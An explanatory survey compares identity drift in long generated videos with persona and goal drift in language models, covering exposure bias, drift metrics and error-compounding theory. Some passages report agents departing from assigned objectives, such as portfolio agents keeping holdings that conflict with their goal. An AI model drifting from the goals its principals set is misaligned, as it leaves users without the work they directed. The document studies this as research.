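# Identity drift in long generated video and persona drift in language models: how far the comparison holds

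## What drifts, and how long videos and long conversations are generated

Identity drift is a gradual change in the appearance of a person, object or scene across a generated video or a series of image edits. In persona drift, a language model's behaviour moves away from its default or assigned character as its context, the text it works from, grows longer. Researchers explain both with some of the same ideas, chiefly that a model trained on clean material must continue from its own imperfect output. It is much less clear whether the two are the same failure or only share a vocabulary.

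*Reference Forcing* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a red jacket that slowly turns orange over a generated video. Its comparison frames also show subtler cases. An astronaut's dark visor turns transparent, and a woman's face grows lighter while the strap on her shoulder widens.

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked a coding assistant what its favourite programming language was. With meaningless filler text in its context, the model denied having preferences. With a long stretch of real, unrelated coding work instead, it picked Python and praised its instant feedback loop. The comparison was between two separate contexts, not between the start of one session and hours later, so it shows that the context changed the answer but not how gradually.

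### How a long video is made

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. In training, developers add random noise to real video and have the network estimate what they added. To generate a clip, the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. Most video diffusion models process all the frames of a clip at once, so later frames can influence earlier ones, and nobody can watch any of the clip until all of it is finished. Wan2.1, an open model that much of this research builds on, makes five-second clips.

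Autoregressive models go further by making the video in order, each piece conditional on the pieces before it. For a video of three pieces, the probability of the whole is p(x₁, x₂, x₃) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂). Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self Forcing*, combined this chain with diffusion in a system that many later projects use as their base. Shin, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Distribution Forcing for Long Video Generation at Test Time*, describe the same loop in more detail:

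1. The model fills a new chunk, typically three frames in compressed form, with random noise.
2. It denoises the chunk in four steps. After each of the first three it mixes in a smaller dose of fresh noise for the next. All the while the chunk attends to the KV cache, which holds keys and values for earlier chunks. The keys determine which parts of the history bear on the part in hand, and the values carry the content that the model takes from them.
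3. The finished chunk passes through the network once more, now without noise, and the model writes the resulting keys and values into the cache.
4. The next chunk starts from new noise and attends to the longer cache.
5. Once the cache is full, the model drops the oldest entry each time it adds one.

The result is a rollout, a long output that the model generates by repeatedly building on its own previous output. Each chunk starts from fresh noise and the network's weights never change, so Shin and colleagues reason that drift can enter a new chunk only through the cache. The cache also holds more than the picture, because each entry depends on the older entries its chunk attended to when the model wrote it. The same chunk can therefore produce different cache entries.

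LongLive, the model that Zhao and colleagues extend, uses a short attention window. Each new chunk attends to itself, the two chunks before it and the first chunk of the video. The first chunk's frames stay in the cache permanently, and researchers call such frames sink frames. A plain rolling cache eventually drops the opening frames, as it does all others.

### How a conversation or an agent run grows

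A language model generates text in a simpler loop. The model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), the software picks one and appends it to the text, and the process repeats. A KV cache stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to recompute them at each step.

In an agent run, much of the text comes from outside the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent works. The opening prompt contains a system message, descriptions of the available tools, the developer's and user's standing instructions, the current folder, and finally the user's request. Each message has a role, and the roles have a fixed order of priority: system, developer, user, assistant. The model either answers or requests a tool call, such as a command that prints a file. The software runs the command,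 appends the output and sends the whole enlarged prompt back to the model. A single turn can include hundreds of such calls.

Nothing already in the list changes until the context nears its limit. The software then replaces the list with a much shorter one, a step called compaction. In an early version, the replacement was a summary that the model itself wrote.

Differences in how the two systems handle history and prompts already weaken the comparison. A text-to-video model's history consists entirely of its own frames, while an agent's history also includes user messages and tool output. The video model's cache drops old material one chunk at a time, whereas the agent keeps its history word for word until it loses much of it at once. The video model also generates every chunk under the same text prompt, while an agent's system prompt gets farther from the newest text as the conversation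 grows.

### Exposure bias

Exposure bias links the two loops. It is the mismatch between training on clean histories and generating from the model's own imperfect output. Under the usual training method, teacher forcing, developers give the model the real preceding frames or words and train it to predict what follows. A video model trained this way has only continued real footage, but in use it has to continue its own. It generates the twentieth chunk from earlier chunks that are each slightly off, and any errors in the twentieth then affect the twenty-first.

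Video researchers took the idea from work on text. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) trace it to a 2015 paper in which Ranzato and colleagues proposed using reinforcement learning to teach a language model to recover from its own mistakes. Huang and colleagues say that methods from the same period, when recurrent networks were standard, inspired Self Forcing, which has the video model generate its own chunks during training.

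Drift can continue even after developers remove exposure bias, the mismatch between training and generation conditions. *Trajectory Forcing* (2026) cites reports of colour shift and blur in such models and concludes that exposure bias cannot be the only cause. Video length also matters. Self Forcing trains on five-second rollouts, and Huang and colleagues still saw quality fall in much longer videos.

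### What the opening of a run fixes

Visual identity is the look of one particular person, object or scene. A text prompt barely specifies it, because "a woman in a red jacket" could describe many different women. The first frames determine which woman appears, unless the user provides a reference image beforehand. *Live Avatar* (2025), a system that animates a talking figure from speech, keeps such an image in the cache as a sink frame. The game-like world model in *Infinite Interactive World Rollout on a Single Desktop GPU* (2026) has a separate memory for the appearance of the player's character.

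A persona is the recognisable manner and self-description of a language model's answers. It can come from training, which gives the model a default assistant character, and *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measures drift as distance from that default. It can also come from a system prompt that assigns a role, and *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) defines drift as progressive divergence from that role. Ding and colleagues use a safer definition. They define drift as a change in the observable register of the answers, relative to matched contexts, and do not assume that the model has a lasting self.

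An agent's goal is the objective it receives at the start of its run, usually in the system prompt or the user's first message. Goal drift is the agent's departure from that objective. Either goal drift or a change in the agent's manner can occur without the other. Video has no good counterpart to goal drift, because the closest thing to a goal is the prompt, which applies anew to each chunk.

The assigned role is the better match for a face, because both fade as generation continues and the model drifts back toward what it learned in training. In *Custom Forcing* (2026), a user supplies reference images of a subject, and an image-recognition network scores how closely the subject in the video resembles them. With nothing to counteract drift, that score falls from 0.61 to 0.44 over thirty seconds. The subject also moves slightly toward a generic member of its category, as its resemblance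 to a video made without the references rises from 0.395 in the first third to 0.418 in the last. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* cites a similar pattern in text, where models lose track of the user's constraints and go back to their default responses.

Drift from the default persona goes in the opposite direction. The assistant that picked Python was drifting away from the character it acquired in training. A video model can't drift in this way because training doesn't give it a default face.

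### Three failures under one name

Researchers use the word "drift" loosely. Shin and colleagues use it for shifting colours and textures and fading motion, while Zhao and colleagues use it mainly for changes in how the subject and background look. At least three failures need separate names, because each has a different counterpart in text.

**Loss of quality** is the most visible kind of drift. In video, colours oversaturate, detail blurs, and movement slows or freezes. The nearest thing in text is a falling rate of correct steps, which Sinha and colleagues measured on a simple task of keeping a running sum. Unlike an oversaturated frame, though, a wrong sum still looks well formed, so text can fail at its task while staying fluent.

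**Change of identity** can happen without any loss of quality. Zhao and colleagues point out that a drifted clip may still look realistic, so training on short windows does not penalise it. In *Goodbye Drift*, Bendel, Bailey and colleagues (2026) explain that when a model redraws an existing video, an outline or depth map for every frame holds the structure in place, but errors in identity and appearance still accumulate.

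Persona drift is the obvious counterpart, and the answer about Python was also fluent. The timing matches less well, since the likeness in *Custom Forcing* declines steadily, while Ding and colleagues often found the full shift at the earliest point they measured, with no further growth. The topic of a conversation also matters. In *The Assistant Axis*, all three models tested moved away from the assistant persona in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. The user's choice of topic may cause this drift without any error by the model.

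**Forgetting of earlier content** shows in video when an object leaves the picture and comes back different. Bendel and colleagues call this a failure of continuity and distinguish it from drift. They say a model that resets its cache in effect starts a new clip from the last few frames, and a returning object may have a different colour or be a different object. Anthropic's guide to managing an agent's context describes a similar problem in text, which it calls context rot, where the model accurately recalls less of its context as the context fills. This is the loosest match between video and text because the mechanisms differ. The video model no longer has the old frames, while the language model still has the old text but uses it less well, at least until compaction removes that text and leaves the model in much the same position.

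LongLive is evidence that identity can change even when a model has not lost the first frames. It never drops its first chunk, yet the visor and the strap still change in the examples from Zhao and colleagues.

Some faults in long videos fit none of these categories. *Helios* (2026) describes scenes that abruptly jump back to an earlier state and start to cycle, and suggests that the cause may be how models number frames in time.

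### Who has compared the two media

Explicit comparisons between video models and language models are brief. Sinha and colleagues open by comparing the unsolved problem of keeping long videos consistent with the failures of language models on long tasks, but they test only text. Their main finding is self-conditioning, in which a model becomes more likely to make errors when its history contains its own earlier errors. They liken this to reports that models' personalities shift over a conversation, except that here the drift is toward "a personality that makes errors".

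One of the studies behind that remark, *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents* (Choi, Hong and colleagues, 2024), followed nine models through conversations on personal themes. Larger models drifted more, and assigning a persona did not reliably help. The study examined patterns and styles of interaction rather than mistakes, so the likeness between persona drift and self-conditioning is a suggestion that neither study tested. Models that reason at length before answering showed no self-conditioning in the tests by Sinha and colleagues, yet Ding and colleagues found that a model's reasoning tier did not account for how far its persona drifted. This gives some reason to doubt the likeness, but it is only a hint because the tasks and models differ.

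Shengqu Cai, who works on video generation and began a doctorate in computer science at Stanford in 2023, asks in the essay *On "Error Accumulation" in Causal AR World Models* why language models seem almost immune to a problem that ruins long videos. Cai answers that they are not entirely immune, and that exposure bias in text is "essentially the same phenomenon, just less fatal in practice", because of discrete tokens and the breadth of the training text. The essay relies on argument and experience and includes no experiments. It covers the loss of picture quality but does not discuss personas or goals.

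No published study appears to have measured identity drift in video and persona drift in language in a single experiment. *MM-Snowball* (2026) studies models that take an image as input but produce only text. They answer questions about the image over several turns, and because they tend to treat their earlier answers as true, one error makes the next more likely.

Peng, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Unified Multimodal Models to Long-Horizon Interleaved Generation*, come closest. Their model generates text and still images in one sequence, so both enter the same history. The model keeps a record of the meaning of everything so far, but the part that generates images has access only to selected earlier images, because the others interfere with new ones. The test set has 100 illustrated stories with recurring characters and places, and a language model grades the results for character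 identity, memory of scenes and several other qualities. All of these scores concern the images, and none measures whether the narration keeps a consistent voice.

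## How drift is measured in video and in language

Every measure of drift compares the output at some moment with a reference. Drift at time t is D(t) = d(φ(x_t), φ(r)), where x_t is the output and r is the reference. The function φ turns each into features, usually a list of numbers called an embedding, and d is the distance between them. The most common distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between the embeddings, which is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. For text, researchers often skip the embedding and ask a second language model, the judge, whether the output agrees with the reference.

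Two researchers can measure the same video and disagree about whether it drifted, simply because they chose a different r.

### The previous frame or the first one

Suppose a character's feature vector turns by 2 degrees from each frame to the next, always in the same direction. Its cosine similarity with the previous frame's vector is always 0.999, so a measure that compares neighbouring frames gives the video an almost perfect score. But 45 frames after the first, the vector has turned 90 degrees, and its cosine similarity with the original is 0.

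Some scores average the two comparisons. *VBench* (2023), a widely used test suite for generated video, has a subject-consistency score that uses features from DINO, an image network trained without labels. *WorldArena* (2026) describes the calculation, which averages each frame's cosine similarity to the first frame and to the previous frame. For the turning vector, similarity to the first frame averages 0.63 over the 45 steps and similarity to the previous frame averages 0.999. The overall score is therefore a fairly high 0.81, even though the last frame has a similarity of 0 to the first.

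For *Towards Subject Consistency over Dynamic Subject Sets in Video Generation*, Zhang, Zhu and Chen (2026) drew 30-second videos in which 20 geometric shapes enter one after another, and made a growing share of them change smoothly into other shapes, such as a circle into a triangle. Their software tracks each object, cuts it out of the frame and computes features for the cut-out alone. When smooth changes were the only fault, measures that compare neighbouring frames hardly changed. When the researchers added sudden faults as well, endpoint drift (the distance between the start and end of an object's track) rose clearly with the share of faulty shapes, while VBench's subject consistency score stayed almost flat. This is probably only partly because of which frames VBench compares. It also takes its features from whole frames, where one small shape has little effect.

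Real models show the same disagreement. Zhang and colleagues scored three of them on 60-second videos:

| Model | VBench subject consistency (higher is better) | Drift between neighbouring frames (lower is better) | Endpoint drift (lower is better) | VBench motion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongLive | 97.98 | 0.124 | 0.450 | 84 |
| Helios | 94.33 | 0.141 | 0.370 | 96 |
| LingBot-World 2.0 | 94.16 | 0.142 | 0.476 | 99 |

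LongLive, which keeps its first chunk in the cache permanently, ranks first on both of the usual consistency measures, but Helios preserves its subjects better from start to end. LongLive's videos have the least motion.

Comparing each chunk with the previous one is useful for catching sudden damage. *TokenTrim* (Shaulov, Shaar and colleagues, 2026) averages the features of each chunk's frames and compares the result, patch by patch, with that of the chunk before. If the change in the tenth of the patches that changed most exceeds the running average over earlier chunks by more than two standard deviations, the software removes those patches from the cache and generates the chunk again. A steady turn of 2 degrees a step would become part of that average and never trigger a correction.

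The first frame is also an awkward reference because it doesn't include anyone who appears later. Zhang and colleagues therefore build a separate reference for each object from its first few appearances. They report the worst frame as well as the last, because a face that changes and then changes back shows no drift in the last frame. A few fields have a better reference. *WorldLens* (2025), which tests models that generate driving scenes, pairs each generated video with a real recording and computes features for both.

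### Faces and picture quality

For people, the usual feature is an embedding from a face-recognition network such as ArcFace. Ren, Zhang and Xia (2026), in *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models*, used such embeddings to follow identity as one image was edited repeatedly, with each edit starting from the output of the last. They averaged the embeddings of several photographs of a person into a single anchor to reduce the effect of any one photograph's pose or lighting. The score is the cosine similarity between that anchor and the embedding of the face in the edited image.

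The score for OpenAI's image model GPT-Image-2 fell from about 0.71 at the first step to 0.53 after four edits, and the score for a second model, NB2, fell from 0.65 to 0.5. When the researchers gave GPT-Image-2 a stored identity profile of the person, its score fell only from 0.79 to 0.7. The researchers work for Phota Labs, which makes the profile, so the decline without it is the more reliable result. Some of that decline may not be identity drift, because the edits included turning the head, adding sunglasses and zooming out, which each leave less of the face to compare.

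ArcFace also covers only the face, so the red jacket that turned orange in the example from Zhao and colleagues would hardly affect its score. DINO features cover clothes and bodies, but they also change with pose and background, so a lower score may only mean that the scene changed.

Loss of quality needs a different kind of score, and two are common. *Clean Forcing* (Wang, Shin and colleagues, 2026) rates frames with MUSIQ, a network that estimates the quality of a single image, and subtracts the average for the whole video from the average for its first 20%. A positive result means that quality fell. On 50-second videos, the base model scored +11.27 and the corrected version scored -0.16. *Deep Forcing* (Yi, Jang and colleagues, 2025) instead rates aesthetic quality and takes the absolute difference between the first and last five seconds.

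Scores from the two methods wouldn't be interchangeable even if the raters were the same. If quality falls steadily by 10 points over 50 seconds, the first method gives 4 and the second gives 9. The first score is lower because it uses the whole-video average, which includes the good opening. The second method gives zero for a video that collapses in the middle and recovers, and it counts an improvement as drift because it discards the sign of the change.

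Neither score measures identity. If a different person replaced the lead actor halfway through a video and looked just as sharp on screen, both scores could still be close to zero. In the user study by Wang and colleagues, raters preferred the corrected model to Self Forcing in 83.9% of judgments, but they also couldn't compare the subject with how it looked at the start, because they watched only excerpts from the last ten seconds.

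### Why a frozen clip scores well

If all the frames in a video are identical, the cosine similarity between every pair of frames is 1. *WorldArena* calls near-static video a "shortcut" to high consistency scores and reduces the score when motion is too low, so a clip with half the required motion keeps half its score. Other researchers report motion in a separate column without combining the two.

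Results from Wang and colleagues show how misleading a single metric can be. They tested history guidance, a method that steers generation more strongly by the earlier frames. It scored 94.5 for smoothness, the best of any method they ran on that base model, but the videos barely moved, with a motion score of 0.8 out of 100. Their quality still declined. Quality drift was +20.55, the worst in the comparison, and subject consistency was slightly below that of the unmodified model.

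Motion scores can also mislead. Some of the videos that broke down completely scored between 81 and 100 for motion because the software counted the breakdown as movement. Wang and colleagues therefore compare motion with that of real clips and inspect the frames. *Momentum* (2026) also uses real footage, from fixed cameras, and measures how much the outlines of moving objects overlap from one half-second to the next. The average overlap can match that of real footage even when a model removes motion from lively clips and adds it to quiet ones, so *Momentum* also reports how far each clip differs from the real footage.

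The hardest problem is that similarity to the opening can be good or bad. Wang and colleagues compute the DINO similarity between the first and last fifths of a video. Others report a similar measure as consistency, but Wang and colleagues treat a high value as a warning that the scene has failed to progress. Versions of their method with less quality drift generally had more of this "anchoring". A whole-frame similarity score can be high because a woman's face has stayed the same or because she never left her chair. Tracking the subject separately only partly helps, because her appearance is also easier to keep the same if she never turns her head.

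### Measuring a persona

In text, the counterpart of the reference photograph is the description in the prompt. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, define prompt-to-line consistency as

C = (1/T) Σ J(P, r_t),

where P is the persona prompt, r_t is the model's line at turn t, T is the number of lines, and J is a judge's verdict, 1 for consistent and 0 for inconsistent. If three lines out of ten break character, C is 0.7.

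If three of the ten lines in a conversation are judged out of character, the average score is 0.7 whether those are the first three lines or the last three. The average measures how often the model was out of character. To measure drift, a researcher has to plot the verdicts by turn or compare conversations of different lengths.

Line-to-line consistency compares each line with everything the model said earlier, instead of with its prompt, and a line passes only if it contradicts none of the previous ones. In open-ended conversation, Llama-8B-Instruct scored 0.992 line to line but only 0.619 against its prompt. This gap resembles the turning vector, but the cause may be simpler. A model that ignores its persona from the first line and then sticks to the character it has invented would get the same two scores without drifting.

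Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, measure change over time directly. Before a conversation starts, they ask the model three questions: what values guide its decisions, how it copes with stress, and what motivates it at this stage of its life. They ask again at later turns and compute

Drift(t) = 1 − cos(E(A₀), E(A_t)),

where A₀ is the answer given before the conversation, A_t is the answer at turn t, and E is a text-embedding model. The reference is the model's own first answer, much as the opening frames are the reference for a generated face.

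The score depends on the assumption that a paraphrase leaves an embedding nearly unchanged. The measured effects are small. When Luo and Laban changed how the software labels the two speakers in the history, average drift fell by between 0.006 and 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 2. They removed the randomness of sampling by setting the model to give its most probable answer each time, but a longer history could still change the wording of an answer without changing the character it expresses.

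In a third approach, the judge scores answers to questions about the persona. Abdulhai and colleagues derive diagnostic questions and reference answers from the persona prompt. At each turn they infer new answers from the conversation so far, and the judge checks whether these match the reference answers. If the prompt describes a patient who avoids crowds, and the patient begins to look forward to large parties, the answer about social settings no longer matches, even if no single line obviously contradicts the persona.

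Some studies use a different reference or feature. Ding and colleagues compare a model's answers with those the same model gives after meaningless filler, and *The Assistant Axis* measures a feature of the network's internal activity instead of its answers.

### Measuring a goal

An agent's goal is easier to score when the experimenter can count what the agent did. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, put agents in charge of a simulated stock portfolio, with a system prompt that told them to maximise profit or to minimise emissions. Each stock serves one goal at the expense of the other. The score is

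GD = 0.5 − 0.5 × (aligned − misaligned) / total,

where "aligned" is the money in stocks that fit the assigned goal. With a 70/30 split, the difference is 40 out of 100, so GD = 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3. When the agent has invested everything, GD is simply the misaligned share.

Uninvested cash affects the score too. An agent with 40% in aligned stocks and 60% in cash also scores 0.3, even though it has bought nothing that conflicts with its goal. An agent that never invests scores 0.5, so doing nothing doesn't earn a perfect score here, whereas it can in video.

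Doing nothing can still distort the result, because the score measures the agent's holdings, not its latest decisions. Some models that took over another agent's portfolio put all new money into the right stocks but kept the wrong ones they had inherited. Menon and colleagues count this as goal drift, since the prompt explicitly required the agents to use the whole budget. It could equally be a failure to carry out a goal the agent had correctly identified. An agent's score can return to zero after a lapse, unlike the cumulative score in earlier work by Arike and colleagues.

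In a second simulation, agents ordered a hospital queue with instructions to put insured patients first. The score is the number of pairs of patients in the wrong order divided by the largest number possible. With two insured and two uninsured patients, up to four pairs can be wrong. If one uninsured patient stands ahead of both insured ones, two pairs are wrong and the score is 0.5.

### A face has a picture, a persona has to be asked

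A photograph is a direct sample of the face the model should preserve, but a high cosine similarity does not guarantee a likeness. Ren and colleagues note that strangers may miss the details that make a person recognisable, so they collected about 1,000 comparisons for ten of their subjects, using only the subjects themselves and people who knew them as judges.

There is no such sample of a persona. Someone has to write questions, get answers and decide what the answers show, and each step can add error. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) gives an idea of the noise in the first two steps. It gave each simulated persona the same questionnaire five times, with the questions in a different order. The five results were identical for 61% of 9,000 trait scores and differed by no more than a third of a scale point for 78%. The largest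 gap was 2.67 points, so a single reading could be badly off. The study also used multiple-choice scenarios and open-ended questions, and only the open-ended questions need a judge.

Another problem with judges is that people often disagree about what is in character. In the study by Abdulhai and colleagues, pairs of human raters agreed 73% of the time, but their Fleiss' kappa was only 0.30, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means full agreement. The judge matched the human ratings 80% of the time on average, but just under half the time for question-based consistency in casual conversation. Luo and Laban had a judge look for "echoing", in which one speaker takes over the other's role. With their improved history format, the judge reported echoing in 3% to 24% of conversations, depending on the pair of models, while human annotators found none.

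Questions can also disturb the conversation being measured, since every question and answer becomes part of the history. Luo and Laban avoid this by questioning a separate copy of the model with the same history. Researchers who study recorded sessions similarly save a snapshot and probe it. Video needs no such precaution, because measuring a frame doesn't change the next one.

Some changes in a persona are legitimate, since people change their minds and a patient may feel better after good advice. Abdulhai and colleagues admit that their scores may count such changes as errors. *PICon* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of this difficulty by checking facts, such as a persona's age or job, rather than style, values or personality. Its interview opens with ten set questions, continues with 40 that build on the persona's earlier answers, and ends by repeating the first ten. The study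 also put 63 real people through the same interview, which gives a valuable baseline for how consistent a real person is under the same questioning. None of the eight groups of simulated people tested matched the human average on the study's combined score.

### Can a bland persona score well?

Bland answers could inflate persona scores, just as stillness inflates similarity between video frames. If a model answers the question about stress with "I take things one step at a time" both before the conversation and twenty turns later, its drift on Luo and Laban's measure is zero, whatever persona it was supposed to play. Scores based on uniformity have the same weakness. *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior* (2025) splits a response into small units, scores each for a trait and treats a low spread as internal consistency. Judged by that measure alone, a response that is equally bland throughout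 scores very well.

A persona that keeps saying "I'd rather not say" never contradicts itself, so it would get what Kim and colleagues call "vacuously high" consistency. To account for such evasion, they take the harmonic mean of the rate of non-contradiction and the share of questions the persona answers, which is low if either is low. A persona that answers one question in ten and never contradicts itself scores 0.18 instead of 1.

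Some evidence suggests that more complex dialogue scores lower on consistency. Of the three models that Abdulhai and colleagues compared, Llama-8B-Instruct was generally the least consistent. They describe its dialogue as more complex and suggest a trade-off, but this is an impression from three models, and they did not measure complexity. A gain on one consistency measure also need not carry over to another. The model they later trained for prompt-to-line consistency was in one of the two lowest-scoring groups in the interviews by Kim and colleagues, although most of the other groups ran on a different and newer model, Gemini 3 Flash, which may have affected the scores.

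Other results, however, suggest that making personas more alike does not automatically raise their fidelity scores. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) studies what happens when a model plays many personas and they come out alike. Fine-tuning on personas made the simulated population less varied, but did not make each persona more faithful to its description. Blandness is also a failure when the persona is distinctive. For example, a depressed patient who becomes pleasant and cheerful after a few turns loses points on prompt-to-line consistency.

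A score that requires the persona's own traits is much harder to inflate than one that only checks for contradictions. *EduPersona* (2025), which tests simulated students, also tells its judge to mark down repetitive or formulaic expressions of a trait. But the judge looks only at the student's final response and must ignore earlier turns, so it would miss a catchphrase repeated in every answer.

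The closest equivalent to a motion score in text is a measure of variety. *PersonaFingerprint* (2026), which simulates people browsing the web, reports the diversity of their behaviour alongside its persona-consistency score, to guard against sessions that follow a rigid script. Luo and Laban check whether conversations by the same persona resemble each other more than those by different personas. When GPT-4o-mini played both speakers, the closest match to a conversation came from the same persona 96% of the time, compared with 2% by chance. Interchangeable personas could not produce that result, but each persona came with its own subject to discuss, so some of the matching may reflect what the speakers talked about rather than how they behaved.

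## Theories of how errors build up, and why they might not

The simplest theory of drift treats every step as a separate gamble. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and no step affects any other, the chance that the first t steps are all right is p^t. Setting p^t equal to a chosen success rate s and solving for t gives the horizon, the longest task the model completes with probability s:

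H = ln(s) / ln(p).

For a success rate of 50%, a per-step accuracy of p = 0.99 gives a horizon of 69 steps, and p = 0.999 gives 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would hardly show on a test of single steps, makes the feasible task ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues use the formula to make this hopeful point. They also say that it assumes accuracy is constant and independent from step to step and that the model never corrects itself, and that real language models satisfy neither assumption.

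Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University and, at the time, Meta, drew a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same formula. According to *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of notes on his July 2023 keynote, LeCun argued that if each token has probability e of being wrong, an answer of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)^n, so language models that write one token after another can never become reliably factual. With e = 0.01, a 500-token answer would be right less than 1% of the time. In slides for a March 2024 talk, LeCun (2024) defines e as the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers, and calls the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

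### Errors that a model can undo

The algebra is sound, so the dispute is about whether it describes real models. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, suggests an alternative account in which a model that goes off track has some chance of recovering. Suppose it goes off track with probability 0.01 per step and recovers with probability 0.1 per step. As the run gets longer, the share of steps it spends on track settles at 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.01), or about 91%. Miranda proposes testing which account better fits success rates at different lengths, especially when a program such as a proof checker can reject bad steps, but gives no results.

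There is already good evidence against a constant e. Commenters on the LessWrong forum post *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* pointed out that a model reasoning in writing can reach a wrong answer, notice the mistake and revise the answer. In the running-sum task of Sinha and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps when it had to answer immediately, while R1, its reasoning version, managed more than 100. R1 writes far more tokens before answering, which should have made it less accurate if every token carried the same risk of an unrecoverable error.

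One commenter defended a weaker form of LeCun's argument, saying that any difference between a model and the source of its training text makes the model's typical long outputs exponentially less probable under that source, so the model must eventually work with text unlike anything it trained on. Another replied that a long text only has to make sense, even if the source probably wouldn't have produced it. The reply seems right for persona too, since an assistant can have a conversation unlike any in its training data and still sound like itself.

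The chance of a flawless run depends only on how accurate the model is after a clean history, so nothing that happens after the first error can change it. The independence assumption matters for how bad a flawed run becomes, which the formula does not measure. If errors make further errors more likely, as in self-conditioning, two models with the same horizon could end up in very different states.

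### When a learner meets states it never trained on

In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) studied what happens after the first error when a learner copies an expert, for example to steer a car in a racing game. Let T be the number of steps and ε the probability that the learner makes a mistake in a situation the expert would have encountered. If each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, the learner's total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε.

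One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make a first mistake, and the other from the number of steps that can go wrong afterwards. After a mistake, the learner may be in a state the expert never reached, with no examples to follow. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen in which a predictor has an error rate of 1% when it receives the correct previous output. When it runs on its own output for 100 steps, their formula gives about 29 expected mistakes instead of one.

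In their remedy, an algorithm called DAgger, the learner acts and the expert then gives the action it would have taken in each situation the learner reached. These answers are added to the training data, and the process repeats. If the learner's error rate on the states it reaches is ε, the extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With ε = 0.0001 and u = 5, a run of 1,000 steps has an extra cost of at most 0.5, compared with 100 under the first bound. Doubling the length of the run doubles the DAgger bound and quadruples the first bound.

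The comparison makes DAgger look a little better than it is, because ε is measured on different states in the two bounds, and a learner may well have a higher error rate on the states it reaches itself than on the expert's. The linear result also assumes that an expert is available to label the learner's states and that mistakes are recoverable. If the expert could get back on course within a few steps, u stays small, but otherwise u can be as large as T, which makes the bound quadratic again.

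That last condition is hard to meet for identity drift. The "expert" that a video model copies is real footage, in which an orange jacket stays orange from one second to the next. If a generated jacket has wrongly turned orange, even a perfect imitator would keep it orange unless it compared the jacket with the opening frames. Likewise, a faithful continuation of a conversation in which a character has already changed will usually keep the changed character. Training a model on its own output exposes it to such states, but the model needs another source of information about which jacket or character to return to.

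Later theory suggests that length is less of a problem than the T² bound implies. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed imitation with the logarithmic loss, the usual loss for language models. It penalises a model more when the model gives the correct next action less probability, and minimising it over every step fits the probability of whole sequences. They found that the amount of training data needed does not grow with length if the total reward for a run has a fixed range, and the family of models is not too complex and includes one that matches the expert exactly. In their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, performance did not get worse with length. Results for generated text were similar but less clear-cut.

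That result depends largely on the condition about an exact match. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when no model in the family can represent its target. Even if the best available model has a squared error of ε² over the whole sequence, next-token training can produce one whose squared error grows in proportion to ε² times the length, until it reaches a ceiling. The paper shows that no objective that adds up a loss for each token can avoid this growth in general. One example of such a mismatch is distilling a powerful teacher into a weaker student. The open video models in this research are often such students. Cai notes that Self Forcing used a teacher with 14 billion parameters for a student with 1.3 billion. The theorem doesn't cover the losses used to train those students, but it gives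 a reason to expect drift from small distilled models in particular.

Experiments on older language models gave conflicting results. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) found that the mismatch between training and generation did some harm, but that the harm did not increase with the length of the text the model was continuing. It attributed this to the models recovering by themselves. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, found that errors did accumulate and led to poor text, and that perplexity, the standard measure of how well a model predicts text, did not capture this. Both studies concern the quality of text, so they don't settle whether a persona would survive.

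### Forgetting and decay in video

*Error Analyses of Auto-Regressive Video Diffusion Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates two failures within one mathematical framework, Meta-ARVDM. History forgetting is the forgetting of earlier content, and temporal degradation is the loss of quality.

They characterise history forgetting by a conditional mutual information,

I(output; past | input).

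This quantity is how much information the past holds about the correct output beyond what the model's current input contains. Suppose a room's walls are equally likely to be red or blue, and the camera tilts up to a white ceiling until no frame showing a wall remains in the input. When the camera tilts back down, the colour can be determined from the earlier frames but not from the input, so the quantity is one bit. If even one frame showing a wall had stayed in the input, the quantity would be zero. More training can't supply the missing bit, because nothing in the input indicates which colour is correct.

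Wang, Zhang and colleagues prove that giving the model more past frames reduces this kind of error or at worst leaves it unchanged. Standard video metrics don't capture it, so the researchers test whether models can reproduce an earlier scene in a maze or in the game Minecraft. They quantify temporal degradation differently, by adding up the errors from each step, so the total grows linearly if each step contributes about the same amount.

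Models that retrieved more of the past also tended to lose picture quality faster, probably because they also picked up more of the flaws in old frames. Reducing forgetting can therefore make decay worse. Neither forgetting nor decay quite covers changes like the astronaut's transparent visor in the LongLive video, where the first chunk stayed in the cache throughout.

### When each step multiplies the error

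Adding up errors assumes that an old error stays the same size. Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TriTD*, allow it to grow or shrink. Their bound on the error e_c in chunk c is

e_c ≤ ε + κ·|σ_inf(c) − σ_tr(c)| + L·e_(c−1).

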